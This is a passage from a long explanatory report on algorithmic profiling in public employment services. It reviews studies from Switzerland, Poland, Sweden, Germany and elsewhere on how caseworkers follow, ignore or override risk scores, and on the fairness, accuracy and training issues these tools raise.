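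The Ombud and AMS also disagreed about origin. The Ombud treated citizenship as relevant to equal treatment. AMS answered that the law protects ethnic origin, which nobody can infer from three categories as broad as Austrian, EU and other. That is largely true for an individual. But across a whole register, people with citizenship from outside the EU will differ sharply in ethnic origin from Austrian citizens, so a lower weight for them will mostly affect ethnic minorities.

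### Are caseworkers any fairer?

Agencies reply that the scores should be compared with the judgement of caseworkers working alone. AMS told the Ombud that the quality of the system depends above all on whether advisers' personal judgement would give better forecasts. The same comparison can be made for discrimination. A caseworker can hold a jobseeker's accent or age against her without writing anything down, whereas a model's treatment of women and men can be measured. If caseworkers alone would discriminate more, an unequal model may still be an improvement.

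There is less evidence for this reply than its popularity suggests. The Swiss records show how caseworkers assigned jobseekers to programmes in 2003, without scores. Non-citizens were 36% of jobseekers but got only 21% of the places on computer courses and 30% of those in vocational training, the two programmes that Zezulka and Genin estimate did most to prevent long-term unemployment. They got 66% of the places on language courses, which had about half the estimated effect. Women were 44% of jobseekers and got 33% of the places in vocational training but 60% of those on computer courses.

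Prejudice could explain these figures, but so could language needs and jobseekers' own preferences, which the shares don't take into account. Someone who speaks little German, for example, may need a language course before any other. The shares show that places were very unevenly spread before any software was in use, and that caseworkers gave the higher-risk group fewer of the most effective courses. In the simulation, ranking by ordinary scores and choosing the best programme cut the gap between non-citizens and citizens from 15.8 points to 9.5. The same ranking with a random choice of programme cut it to 11.4, so most of the improvement did not depend on caseworkers knowing which programme was best.

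The comparison is missing for Germany and Austria. German caseworkers have long estimated how hard each jobseeker will be to place, but the German researchers found no published information on how accurate or even-handed those estimates are. In Austria, Kocher told parliament that nobody had carried out an expert review of AMAS before its test phase, and that AMS had planned to evaluate it only after the national launch, which never happened.

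## What do caseworkers do when they are shown a prediction?

When software shows a caseworker a prediction, she can ignore it, copy it, or weigh it against her own view. The prediction can also influence things its designers did not intend, such as how much time she gives each person. An agency cannot tell from a model's accuracy which of these will happen.

Arni and Körtner (2026), in *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment*, describe the first three responses with a weighted average:

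new estimate = λ × own estimate + (1 − λ) × prediction

Suppose a caseworker expects a jobseeker to need 200 days to find work and the software predicts 100. If λ, the weight she gives her own estimate, is 1, she stays at 200. If it is 0.75, she moves to 175, and if it is 0, she accepts the software's 100. The best weight depends on whose estimates are more accurate, so ignoring a poor model is good judgement. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it. Algorithm aversion is refusing to use an algorithm even when it would help.

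The main studies of how caseworkers react to predictions are fairly old. Two randomised trials took place in Switzerland, in 2005 and in 2013–14, and Poland ran its profiling system from 2014 to 2019. All three tools were simpler than the machine-learning models that some agencies use today. Caseworkers might trust a newer tool more, so the effects may differ in size, but caseworkers still have short meetings and supervisors who check results.

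### The Swiss trial of 2005

The first Swiss tool, Statistically Assisted Programme Selection, was a targeting tool. It predicted how many months of stable work each jobseeker would have over the next year if they started each type of programme now, or no programme for the time being. A job counted as stable if it lasted at least three months. *Targeting Labour Market Programmes* (Behncke, Frölich and Lechner, 2009) gives an example of the predictions for one person.

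| Option | Predicted months of stable work |
|---|---|
| No programme for now | 6.7 |
| Computer skills training | 6.1 |
| Further training in her occupation | 5.7 |
| Language skills training | 4.1 |
| Employment programme | 3.0 |
| Job search and personality courses | 2.7 |

The screen marked the best options in green and the worst in red. In this case the best group contained the top two, because the data did not reliably show which was better. Caseworkers could choose any programme, but the researchers advised them to pick from the best group and to slightly prefer the one with the highest number.

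The trial ran in 21 employment offices until December 2005. A lottery gave 146 caseworkers access to the predictions and left 137 without. The researchers randomized caseworkers rather than jobseekers because a caseworker who saw predictions for half of her clients might apply what she learned to the other half.

Most caseworkers made little use of the tool. They looked up predictions for only 37% of the jobseekers they could have checked, and 21 caseworkers never looked at any. Hardly anyone in Geneva used the predictions, so the researchers left Geneva out of most of their analysis. Elsewhere, the programme a jobseeker was sent to within 90 days matched the top recommendation in 12% of cases. The rate was the same for clients of caseworkers without access, for whom the researchers had also calculated predictions, and picking an option at random would have matched about as often. Counting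 a match with any programme in the best group, the rate was 29% for both groups of caseworkers.

The few caseworkers who looked at the predictions may have followed them, with the effect hidden by the many who did not look. Comparing cases where caseworkers looked with cases where they did not would be misleading, because they chose which cases to look up. Comparing the groups with and without access avoids this problem, because access was assigned by lottery. If looking up a prediction made a caseworker ten percentage points more likely to follow it, a 37% look-up rate should have raised the match rate in the group with access by 3.7 points. Behncke and colleagues used the lottery to estimate the effect of looking up a prediction 40 times, for different regions and groups. Only one estimate was statistically significant, and it was negative.

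Employment did not differ clearly between the two groups either, as one would expect when the choice of programmes had not changed. The trial therefore does not show whether the recommendations were good.

The programmes that caseworkers chose without the software were very different from those it recommended. The researchers suggest that caseworkers were too confident in their own experience, or feared that the tool would later limit their freedom. Similar fears had already helped to stop the Canadian targeting system, which staff saw as a threat to their jobs. Caseworkers may also have had a different goal from the one the software was designed for. In a survey, about 40% of Swiss caseworkers said their main goal for low-skilled clients was to improve their personal situation, and only 25% chose a rapid return to work. A prediction of months in work over the next year is not much help to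 a caseworker who mainly wants to support a client through a crisis.

In an earlier version of the paper, Behncke, Frölich and Lechner (2007) concluded that an agency that wants staff to use such a system must either restrict their discretion or reward them for complying. In the 2009 version they are more cautious and suggest payments mainly for pilots, so that researchers can test whether the recommendations work. Using payments this way is sensible, because a permanent bonus would also reward caseworkers for following bad recommendations and ignoring what they know about a client's motivation.

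### A forecast in Fribourg

The second Swiss experiment tested an unemployment forecast that came without advice about what to do. The canton of Fribourg temporarily used a tool that predicted how many days each newly registered person would need to find a job, so that caseworkers could spot people at risk of long-term unemployment early and give them more support.

Arni and Körtner analysed 3,183 people who registered between October 2013 and February 2014, and their 86 caseworkers. At the first meeting, the caseworker recorded the jobseeker's motivation, self-confidence, wage expectations and quality of applications, and estimated how long the search would take. The software then showed its own prediction in 1,572 cases, selected at random, and hid it in the other 1,611, so every caseworker had clients of both kinds. According to the trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, *Algorithmic Profiling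 and the Beliefs of Caseworkers and Jobseekers* (2026), the screen showed the prediction in days next to the caseworker's own estimate, along with a "barometer" and a sentence rating the risk of long unemployment from low to high.

Staff disliked the tool from the start. They found the questionnaire slow and repetitive, and most refused to complete it until supervisors made it almost compulsory. The analysis therefore begins in October 2013, after a training session had raised participation to about 90%.

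The predictions came from a survival model, the type that Arbetsförmedlingen adopted ten years later. It had 12 versions, one for each combination of sex, age band (three) and language (French or German), and each used about 250 variables. On the data the developers used to build it, the predictions were off by 58 to 93 days on average.

In the live trial, the model was nearly useless, explaining less than 1% of the variation in how long people stayed unemployed. Caseworkers' own guesses explained 3.3%, which is also very little. When the model predicted 100 more days of unemployment for one person than for another, the first person stayed unemployed only about 4 days longer on average. For the same gap in caseworkers' guesses, the difference was 33 days. Both underestimated how long people would stay unemployed, caseworkers by 82 days on average and the model by 65.

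The training data may be part of the problem. The canton had collected the questionnaire answers for only five months before the developers built the model, and many of the people in the data were still out of work. The developers used similar past cases to estimate how long these people would be unemployed, but nobody had recorded motivation or self-confidence in those cases. The questionnaire answers therefore could not help the model recognise people who would be unemployed for a long time.

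Arni and Körtner note that about 60% of the predictions would have moved the caseworker's estimate in the right direction. This is an easy test to pass because caseworkers' estimates were usually too short, so any longer estimate would often have been an improvement.

### More attention for the easy cases

The forecast was poor, so caseworkers should have given it little weight, and they mostly did. About three months after the first meeting, they estimated again how long the job search would take, though only 37% of cases have both estimates. Caseworkers revised their estimates as they got to know their clients, whether or not they had seen the forecast, and seeing it made little difference. The main exception was clients with a predicted duration of 90 days or less. For them, caseworkers who had seen the forecast cut their estimates by roughly 24 days more than those who had not, though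 that result is imprecise.

Caseworkers' behaviour changed more than their estimates. The researchers looked at whether the caseworker held a second meeting within 30 days, sent the person on a support programme, imposed a sanction or asked for more job applications. Only the share of people who got an early second meeting changed. Among people with a short predicted duration, that share was about 6 percentage points higher when the caseworker had seen the prediction. There was no clear change for people with medium or long predictions.

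This was the reverse of what the canton wanted. It also went beyond the official guidelines, which set only one meeting every two months for the most employable people and one or two a month for those with some obstacles.

The people who got the extra attention left unemployment sooner. Within three months, the share who had left for a job was 6.6 percentage points higher than among similar people whose forecast had stayed hidden. After a year the estimated gap was 5 percentage points, but it was too uncertain to distinguish this group from other jobseekers. Their later earnings were similar, and they were no more likely to register as unemployed again, so the faster exits do not seem to have come from pushing people into worse jobs.

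Early meetings alone can hardly explain this. If 6 more people in every hundred had an extra meeting and 6.6 more found work, the extra meetings would have had to produce about one job each. Caseworkers may have pressed or encouraged these clients in ways that the records do not show. The lowest wage that jobseekers said they would accept fell by about 360 francs a month more in this group, which hints at this, but the figure is too imprecise to rely on. Chance may also have inflated the effect on exits.

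The forecasts were so poor that people predicted to have short spells of unemployment were not much easier to place than the others. The tool therefore directed extra help to an almost random group. If staff reacted in the same way to a more accurate model, it could do more harm by drawing their attention away from the people who needed it.

### Blame for missing a forecast

Arni and Körtner attribute the result to how supervisors judge caseworkers. The Swiss system scores each employment office on four indicators. Half of the score depends on the number of days of benefit paid, and the rest depends on long-term unemployment, expired benefit entitlements and repeat registrations. In a survey, 23% of caseworkers had written targets linked to this score, and another 57% had supervisors who discussed performance without formal targets.

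Suppose a jobseeker has been out of work for 200 days. A supervisor who knows only this cannot tell whether the case was hard or the caseworker did too little. If the file also contains a forecast of 80 days, the caseworker is under pressure to explain the difference. If the forecast is 250 days, she looks good and has an excuse for the time it has taken.

In the model, a caseworker avoids blame if the person finds work within a benchmark of κ times the predicted duration *p*. Let *b* be the number of days she now expects the search to take without extra effort, and *e* the share of that time she can save by working harder, between 0 and 1. The least effort that meets the benchmark is:

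e = 1 − κp ÷ b

The table works through some invented cases with κ = 1, so that the benchmark equals the forecast.

| Days the caseworker expects (b) | Days predicted (p) | Effort needed to avoid blame (e) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 120 | 0 |
| 100 | 80 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.50 |
| 300 | 80 | 0.73 |

The first caseworker can relax. The second can avoid blame with a modest effort, so she probably makes it. The last would have to shorten the job search by almost three-quarters, and may decide that she will miss the benchmark even if she tries. In a fuller version of the model, where luck also affects how long people are unemployed, extra effort is again most worthwhile when the benchmark is strict but achievable. That should be when the software and the caseworker both expect the person to leave unemployment quickly.

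Another possible explanation is that staff prefer easy cases, which economists call cream-skimming, because easy clients are pleasant to work with and make the statistics look good. A caseworker with this preference could act on it without software, because she already has her own idea of who is easy. Arni and Körtner could test this because caseworkers had written down their estimates before seeing any forecast. Where the forecast stayed hidden, people whom caseworkers expected to find work quickly did not get more early meetings than others.

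When caseworkers saw the forecast, their behavior roughly fit the blame model. The estimates imply that the share of people with an early second meeting rose by about 13 percentage points among those whom both the software and the caseworker expected to find work within 90 days. The share fell by 7 points among those whom both put in the middle range, between 91 and 180 days. Caseworkers may have taken some of the extra time for the first group from the second.

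This shift of time is a problem for the design because each caseworker had clients in both groups. If she moved time from clients with hidden forecasts to clients with visible ones, the difference between the groups would overstate the gain from showing forecasts. Behncke and colleagues had avoided a similar spillover by randomizing caseworkers.

The blame explanation also depends on supervisors seeing the forecasts. Arni and Körtner assume that they did but give no direct evidence. They also acknowledge that they do not know whom caseworkers believed they could help most. A caseworker who sees that the forecast matches her own optimism might conclude that one more meeting will settle the case, and she would then behave as the blame model predicts. An experiment would distinguish the two explanations if it showed caseworkers the forecasts and let supervisors see only a random subset.

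It is also unclear how many comparisons the researchers made. The trial's public record dates from mid-2026, twelve years after the trial ended, so no published plan had fixed in advance which outcomes and groups they would examine. The result for early meetings is statistically strong. It holds in some analyses that drop the three bands of predicted duration but weakens in the simplest one. The result is worth taking seriously as a warning, but it comes from a single canton and a single poor model.

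### Poland's few overrides

In Fribourg, a caseworker could get into trouble by missing a forecast. Polish caseworkers ran a risk if they disagreed with a recommendation.

The Polish tool used fixed rules. *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025) describes a 24-item questionnaire. The system already held the answers to eight items, such as age and education, and the caseworker filled in the other 16 during an interview. Each answer earned between 0 and 8 points, and the total placed the person in one of three profiles, though caseworkers had the final say. The second profile gave access to most support programmes. People in the third did not have to look for work, but they had no right to regular programmes, and there were almost no alternatives.

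Caseworkers rarely changed the computer's choice. Early statistics showed that they did so in just under 1% of cases, according to *Poland*, an AlgorithmWatch article by the researcher Jedrzej Niklas. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur put the share below 4%.

This only partly shows automation bias, because caseworkers did not trust the tool. In an official evaluation, 44% of local offices called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed. In *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022) found staff who were critical of the algorithm but still reluctant to overrule it. Warning staff about automation bias would not solve this reluctance, which is a different problem from failing to notice a mistake.

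Niklas reports that they were reluctant because most lacked the time to think about each case, and they feared trouble with supervisors if someone later questioned their decision. The software added to the pressure by requiring a justification only when caseworkers departed from its choice. Arni and Körtner cite similar findings by Alex Albright that following an algorithm's recommendation gives judges who set bail some protection if a released defendant reoffends.

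Caseworkers also sometimes disagreed less openly, by choosing questionnaire answers that would produce the profile they wanted. This was not difficult, since they had to fit whatever a jobseeker said about the main obstacle to finding work into one of 22 set answers. Some adjusted the result to match what the jobseeker hoped for.

The override rate is a poor measure of agreement because caseworkers can change an answer to get a different profile instead of formally overriding the recommendation. Suppose that in 1,000 interviews caseworkers disagree with the software 100 times. They change an answer in 60 of these cases, let the recommendation stand in 30, and formally override it in 10. The official override rate is 1%, although staff disagreed in 10% of cases and got the result they wanted in 7%. The altered answers also stay on file and may mislead later users of the data. To find out how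 often its staff disagree with the software, an agency would also have to look at edited answers, especially those that move a person from one category to another.

Local habits also affected how staff used the software. In many Polish offices staff in effect let the computer decide, while in others they used its result as one part of a wider assessment. A national average does not show this variation, and two jobseekers with the same answers could get different treatment depending on where they lived.

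### Different caseworkers, different uses

Similar differences appear within a single agency. In a French study by Delpierre and colleagues, some advisers ignored the profiling tool and entered the data afterwards, some used it to check their own diagnosis, and others left most of the diagnosis to it. The study is one of nine qualitative studies from six European countries reviewed in *Algorithmic Profiling in Public Employment Services*, a conference draft by Sirman-Winkler, Szafran and Wang (2024).

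Older French advisers with public-service status were more reluctant to use the tool than younger ones. Job security may explain this better than age, since advisers who are hard to dismiss can more easily ignore instructions. The agency, then called Pôle emploi, stopped using the word "profiling" because it caused so much tension. It also began showing advisers the reasons behind a score, which one former adviser welcomed because he had previously seen only the number. When caseworkers can see the reasons, they can at least spot outdated facts instead of having to accept or reject the score as a whole.

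Some reactions concerned paperwork more than trust. Danish caseworkers found the official categories too crude and added facts the system did not record, such as mental illness. One kept her own summary of every client in a separate document because she could not read several notes at once in the case system. In the Netherlands, some staff did not know exactly what the terms on their dashboard meant and entered the wrong data. Sirman-Winkler and colleagues conclude that the tools increased administrative work, although agencies had introduced them to reduce it. Their review covers several kinds of software besides profiling, including case-management systems. Interviews with a few dozen staff also cannot show how common each reaction is.

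Research in Portugal also found no single pattern. Zejnilović, Lavado and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Long-Term Unemployment Risk Assessment in Use*, studied counsellors who saw each person's risk of long-term unemployment and were supposed to assign support accordingly. They describe the counsellors' reactions as attachment to the decision or detachment from it, and stress how complicated it is for a public agency to get the promised benefits from such a score. Counsellors may set aside an accurate score to keep control of a decision, or accept an inaccurate one to avoid responsibility for it.

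## Are decisions better when caseworkers can override the software?

Polish caseworkers formally overrode their software in fewer than 4% of cases. Swedish caseworkers did so in 13.5% of cases in 2022, often enough for a researcher to check whether the overrides improved the results.

### The arguments

The main argument for discretion is that a caseworker learns things in the meeting that are missing from the data. The warehouse worker may mention that a friend has promised her a job in March, or that she stopped applying after her last rejection. Rambjer lists preferences, motivation, search ability and eligibility for programmes among the things that perhaps only the caseworker knows. For *Detective work and invisible assessments* (2025), Volckmar-Eeg and Andresen did fieldwork in the offices of Nav, Norway's welfare agency, on how caseworkers gather and interpret such information. They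 argue that agencies need to understand this work before deciding how to combine it with automation.

Caseworkers might also improve decisions by judging who would benefit from a course, which a risk score does not measure. The Swedish agency wants its programmes to raise employment as well as reach those in need, so a caseworker who can make that judgement well could improve on even a perfect risk score.

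Other arguments for allowing overrides do not depend on accuracy. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a paper on software for college advisers, cites research showing that strict orders to follow an algorithm can make staff resentful and weaken their autonomy. People whom software labels high-risk may also strongly prefer that a person decides.

The case against discretion is that caseworkers' judgement is noisy and sometimes prejudiced, and that they may pursue their own aims, such as sparing a reluctant jobseeker a course. The best-known evidence comes from American bail courts. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these judges did no better than if they had chosen overrides at random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. They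 seemed to make more use of relevant information the algorithm lacked and to overreact less to striking events.

Staff and software can also work well together. Stockholm University's *New Working Paper* describes a trial in which Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills provided algorithmic support for randomly chosen child-protection decisions. Fewer children then went to hospital because of maltreatment.

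### Why a simple comparison misleads

Comparing people whose recommendations caseworkers overrode with people whose recommendations they followed can make overrides look more effective than they are, because caseworkers sometimes override the software for people who already have good job prospects. In one Swedish group, the software recommended coaching, but caseworkers left people to search alone because they already had some work or were about to start a job. About 79% of them were in full-time work within six months, compared with an estimated 55.6% if the agency had left everybody to search alone.

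When caseworkers override the software to place people on a course, the fact that those people find work later is weak evidence that the override was a mistake. The delay arises partly because the course takes up their time, and partly because caseworkers chose them for having poor prospects.

The booking system at the Swedish central offices gives each caseworker a nearly random set of jobseekers. So if caseworkers who often override the software have clients who do worse than other caseworkers' clients, the jobseekers themselves are unlikely to be the reason. Rambjer checked this and found that characteristics such as age, education and occupation explained 23% of the variation in scores, but only 0.03% of the variation in how readily a jobseeker's caseworker left people to search alone.

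Random assignment does not show how someone on a course would have managed without it. Caseworkers who often override the software may also differ in other ways, such as picking better courses. Rambjer found no clear link between frequent overrides and such differences, and private firms and a separate monitoring unit do most of the other work that could affect a jobseeker's chances.

### How Rambjer reconstructed the software's choices

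Rambjer's study covers 130,705 decisions by 892 caseworkers at the central offices in 2022. In four steps, it compares the people each caseworker left to search alone with those the software would have.

1. Subtract the cut-off that applied to each jobseeker from her score. This ranks everyone by how far they were above or below the cut-off, and it reproduces the software's recorded recommendation in 99.8% of cases.
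2. Take the share of jobseekers that a caseworker left to search alone, say 87%, and find the point in the ranking that has 87% of jobseekers above it. These are the people the software would have left alone if it had handed out as many places as she did.
3. Estimate how many of them would have found work unaided. Rambjer uses the method described earlier, extending a line to an imaginary caseworker who helps nobody, but only for the jobseekers above that point.
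4. Compare this estimate with the employment rate of the people the caseworker actually left alone. The higher rate belongs to whoever was better at picking people who could manage.

For example, a caseworker leaves 174 of her 200 jobseekers to search alone, and 98 of them (56.3%) find work. If an estimated 101 of the 174 the software would have chosen (58.0%) would have found work, her rate is 1.7 percentage points lower.

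A comparison of caseworkers and software has to hold constant the share of people left to search alone. Without this adjustment, the two look equally good, at 56.5% for caseworkers and 56.6% for the software. But caseworkers left only 87.4% of people to search alone, while the software would have left 91%, and being more selective should have raised the caseworkers' figure.

### What the overrides did

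Employment among the people caseworkers left to search alone was 1.3 percentage points (2.2%) lower than it would have been if the software had chosen the same share of people. Only 20% of caseworkers did better than the software.

| Who chooses the people to leave alone | Employment rate compared with a lottery (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Caseworkers | +0.5 |
| Software, with the 2022 cut-offs | +1.8 |
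| Software, ranking by score alone | +2.8 |

The software was only slightly better than a lottery, and caseworkers lost most of that advantage. The agency's own cut-offs, which gave priority to people who had been unemployed for longer, lowered performance by another percentage point. (One sentence in Rambjer's paper puts caseworkers 0.5 points below the lottery, but the results table and later discussion put them above it.)

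These figures show how well caseworkers picked out people who needed no help, but not whether overrides reduced employment overall, since caseworkers may have been giving places to people who would benefit more. To test this, Rambjer compared all the clients of caseworkers who overrode often with all the clients of those who seldom did. Going from no overrides to the average rate lowered full-time employment within six months by 1.4 percentage points. Within twelve months, the estimated loss was about half as large and could be due to chance. Total earnings were about 3% lower over both periods, although the twelve-month figure is statistically significant only after adjusting for the share of people the software would have left alone.

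The six-month loss came mostly from which people caseworkers put on programmes, and less from the extra places they gave out. The next table, which uses a slightly larger version of the sample, shows how much the two selections differed.

| Software's recommendation | Caseworker left the person to search alone | Caseworker chose a programme |
|---|---|---|
| Search alone | 107,865 | 10,953 |
| Programme | 6,832 | 5,713 |

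The software would not have recommended a programme for two-thirds of the people who got one, and more than half of those it did recommend for a programme got none. The recommendation made no visible difference near the cut-off score, where the software's advice switches from a programme to searching for work without one. Caseworkers' decisions changed smoothly with the score, with no jump at the cut-off.

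The fifth of caseworkers who beat the software had about the same experience and pay as the rest. They moved fewer people into programmes against the recommendation (5.2% of their cases, compared with 9.2%) and more people out (6.7%, compared with 4.8%). Their clients' employment rate was about five percentage points higher after both six and twelve months. Part of that gap arises because Rambjer identified these caseworkers by the employment rate of the people they left to search alone, who were nearly 90% of their clients.

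The study is the first paper in the doctoral thesis that Rambjer defended in June 2026, and its conclusion has not changed, according to Uppsala University's *Lovisa Rambjer defended her doctoral thesis on 1 June* (2026).

### The reasons caseworkers gave

Caseworkers had to record a reason when they overrode a recommendation for coaching. They recorded 3,161 reasons, mostly in their own words, and Rambjer sorted them by hand. The table covers people whom caseworkers left to search for work alone. Its last column adds Rambjer's estimates to the 55.6% benchmark.

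| Reason | People | In full-time work within six months |
|---|---|---|
| Already working, or starting a job soon | 1,164 | 79% |
| Good chance of finding work | 502 | 62% |
| Already getting help from a body run by employers and unions | 295 | 39% |
| Sits on a company's board, so is ineligible | 448 | 38% |
| Declined to take part | 195 | 24% |

Most of these overrides applied eligibility rules that the software could not check. The comparison is a little unfair to caseworkers, because following the software strictly would have sent ineligible people to coaching. But these cases are too few to explain the 1.3-point gap, and the people with jobs lined up raised caseworkers' figures.

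The 502 people who caseworkers thought had good chances did better than the benchmark, so caseworkers can recognise at least some people who will do well. Rambjer takes this as a sign that poor forecasting does not explain the whole loss and that caseworkers were also pursuing other aims, perhaps trying to place people where a programme would help most. If so, they failed, because employment fell. But caseworkers justified these 502 judgements in writing, usually at a longer follow-up meeting, so the judgements were probably more careful than most.

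The 195 who declined suggest that caseworkers should be cautious about relying on jobseekers' preferences. Only a quarter of the people caseworkers excused found work within six months. Caseworkers must listen to objections, but they can insist on a programme, and refusing can lead to a benefit sanction.

The records don't explain the most common override, which was to choose a programme when the software had recommended searching alone, because caseworkers did not have to give a reason for it. An agency that wants to know why its staff disagree with its software would need to ask about that decision first.

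### Immigrants and natives

The software recommended programmes to 16.1% of immigrants and 6.6% of natives, a ratio of 2.4 to 1. Caseworkers put 15.3% of immigrants and 12.7% of natives on programmes, a ratio of 1.2 to 1. They narrowed the gap mainly by giving natives more places.

Rambjer calls an allocation fair if each group's share of people on programmes is inversely proportional to its chance of finding work unaided. If natives had a 60% chance and immigrants a 40% chance, immigrants should be on programmes 1.5 times as often. By this standard, the software favoured immigrants by about seven percentage points, and caseworkers corrected most of the imbalance.

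The standard is debatable because even accurate scores can produce very unequal shares, as in the earlier example of groups A and B. The Swedish software may have exaggerated the difference between immigrants and natives, but the ratio alone does not prove that it did.

Going from no caseworker overrides to the average rate seems to have lowered natives' employment within six months by about 1.6 percentage points. Rambjer reports no effect on immigrants, but the estimate for them is also negative, at about 0.9 points, and too imprecise to distinguish from zero or from the estimate for natives. The safer conclusion is that overrides did not measurably help either group.

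Caseworkers did not even out every difference. The software recommended programmes slightly more often to women (9.7%) than to men (8.4%), while caseworkers gave them to 12.3% of women and 14.3% of men.

### How far the Swedish result reaches

The study covers one country in one year, and a weak model that the agency replaced in April 2023. Caseworkers might do even worse compared with a more accurate model, or they might do better now that they can see the main factors behind a recommendation.

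The sample leaves out people under 25, many people who had previously been unemployed long-term, and everyone served by local offices, such as people who need a translator. A conversation with a caseworker may add the most information for these groups, because their records are often incomplete or misleading.

The records show no cases of caseworkers sending someone to coaching against the recommendation, because doing so needed a committee's approval. The study therefore cannot show whether caseworkers would have made good decisions in such cases.

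Twelve months is also a short follow-up for vocational training, and fewer than half of the decisions were followed up for that long. Some people whom caseworkers put on courses may have benefited later.

The agency's data do not record the caseworker's decision, so Rambjer had to infer it. In most cases, Rambjer treats people who started a programme within three months as assigned to one, and everyone else as left to search alone. A person who was sent on a course but found a job before it began therefore counts as a success for searching alone.

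The main result also depends on extending the line to a hypothetical caseworker who leaves everyone to search alone. The extension is short, since caseworkers left between 71% and 97% of people to do so. Rambjer also tried doing without the extension, by assuming the worst and then the best about every unknown outcome, but the resulting range was so wide that it included both the caseworkers' and the software's results.

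Rambjer is continuing the work with Peter Fredriksson at IFAU, the Swedish government's labour market research institute. They are studying how overrides affect total employment and the match between programmes and risk, and whether caseworkers' performance relative to the software varies between groups. Data from after April 2023, when caseworkers could override in any direction, would provide a stronger test.

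### Caseworker, jobseeker and model in Germany

The Swedish study judges caseworkers by their decisions, which depend on aims and rules as well as forecasts. In Germany, van den Berg, Kunaschk and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Re-Employment*, compared only the forecasts made by jobseekers, caseworkers and a model. They studied 1,158 people who became unemployed in five regions between August 2012 and January 2013. An interviewer from an independent company asked each person how likely they were to find a job within six months. Caseworkers had recorded whether they expected the same person to find one, usually after a first meeting of about 50 minutes. The model, which averaged many decision trees, was trained on data about people who had become unemployed in the same regions a year earlier.

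| Source of the forecast | Share expected to find work | Forecasts that were correct | Variation in outcomes explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 67% | 64.7% | 8.4% |
| Jobseekers | 80% | 63.0% | 7.6% |
| Caseworkers | 53% | 59.7% | 3.6% |

About 53% of the people found work, so caseworkers predicted the total correctly. Their predictions for individuals were the least accurate, but the differences in accuracy are too small to rule out chance in a sample of this size. Jobseekers were far too optimistic, and 48% said they were certain to find a job.

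Combined forecasts worked better than any single one. The model and the caseworker together explained 10.2% of the variation, the model and the jobseeker 13.0%, and all three 14.0%. Caseworkers therefore had information the model lacked, but the jobseeker's answer already contained much of it. The best rule for combining the forecasts was to predict a job only when the model predicted one and the jobseeker expected one. The rule was right 66.2% of the time, and the caseworker's opinion never changed its prediction. The researchers built and tested the rule on the same people, so it would probably do a little worse on new ones.

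These caseworkers did not see a recommendation and could answer only yes or no. The study therefore measures what they knew, and caseworkers who saw the model's forecast might use that knowledge better or worse. Van den Berg and colleagues advise agencies that want to collect jobseekers' own forecasts to have someone outside the agency ask for them, so that people do not slant their answers.

### When an override should help

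An override is most likely to help when it rests on a specific fact that matters for the decision and is missing from the data. The clearest Swedish example is a jobseeker who already has a job starting next month. An agency can add many such facts to the software by asking about them at registration, which leaves overrides for facts the registration questions don't cover.

A general impression of someone's prospects is a weaker reason to override the software, though not a worthless one. Overrides meant to give places to those who would benefit most have the least support. Estimating a programme's effect on one person is hard even with large datasets, and Swedish caseworkers get little chance to learn from experience. They have no clients of their own, and a local office takes over anyone who joins a programme, so they rarely find out whether their decision was right.

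Overriding also makes less sense when the software solves a problem that staff cannot. The Swiss migration authority has to spread refugees across the cantons under strict quotas, and its officers have little information about where each person would do best. In *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial*, Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues (2026) tested a tool that recommends the canton with the best predicted employment for refugees overall, within those quotas. Unlike the Swedish tool, which predicted only risk, this one compared the options.

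The trial covered 2,000 cases, each a person or family, placed from January 2020. Officers saw a recommended canton for every case and could reject it. Half of the recommendations came from the tool and half from a random draw under the same quotas, and the officers did not know which were which. They mostly followed the recommendations. After three years, at least one adult was in work in 47.7% of the cases with a random recommendation, and the tool raised this share by 5.2 percentage points. The trial shows the value of good recommendations that staff follow, but it had no group in which officers had to obey, so it does not show whether their few overrides helped.

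The tool had no detectable effect on people placed in 2020 and 2021, when the pandemic had changed the labour market but the model still relied on older records. Local knowledge is most useful at such times. For example, a caseworker who knows that the town's hotels have just closed has a good reason to override a recommendation based on their past hiring.

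## What training and oversight do staff get, and does it help?

Human oversight means that staff can understand, question and change what the software recommends. An agency can strengthen it by training caseworkers or by changing the conditions in which they make decisions, such as what the screen shows and who must approve an override. Many public bodies now train staff in AI, but hardly anyone has tested whether the training improves decisions.

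### What the training covers

Most published descriptions of training concern AI in general. The OECD's *Building an AI-ready public workforce* (2026) recommends that ordinary employees learn what AI can do, what its risks are, and why they need to protect data and use their own judgement. Leaders need to understand AI strategy, and technical staff need the skills to build and maintain systems. Most public institutions have no structured way of working out which AI skills their staff need.

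The courses vary in length and format. France's national health insurance fund offers staff a one-hour, self-paced online module on generative AI. Canada's school for civil servants teaches an introductory course to groups in a virtual classroom. In Austria, civil servants can earn a certificate by completing eight days of training on AI, digital or data topics within three years. A one-hour online module can reach every employee, but it leaves little time to practise on real cases. EU law requires organisations that use AI to make sure their staff know enough about it.

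France Travail (2025) describes a free online platform that it shares with other bodies in the French employment network. The platform offers videos, tutorials and webinars on subjects such as removing obstacles to work and supporting particular groups, and is not specific to AI. In 2022, France Travail adopted an AI ethics charter with seven commitments, including fairness and transparency. According to JILPT, an ethics committee of 11 people, chaired by a computer scientist, checks each AI project against these commitments. This review may stop a bad project, but to judge a doubtful recommendation, a counsellor needs to know about the particular tool that produced it.

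For example, a course on Sweden's first model would have had to explain that the model did not account for a jobseeker's own earnings or any job she was about to start. Caseworkers would have needed to practise finding wrong or outdated inputs and rerunning the model, and to learn how to explain to a jobseeker that a factor listed in his decision letter may have lowered his score.

Niklas reports in *Profiling the unemployed* that Poland's scoring system, introduced without such preparation, confused both clerks and jobseekers from the beginning. The system placed 33% of unemployed people in the third profile, which gave access to almost no support, and clerks had to explain that result to them.

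*The Main Barrier to AI Adoption in the Public Sector* (2026) describes a course open to all public servants in Brazil's Federal District. Staff from the health department's internal control office learned what generative AI can and cannot do, then worked with an assistant that drew on the office's legal texts. A person fully reviewed every decision and technical report before the office issued it. Productivity rose, but without a comparison group nobody can tell how much of the gain came from the course and how much from the assistant.

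### Assistants for counsellors

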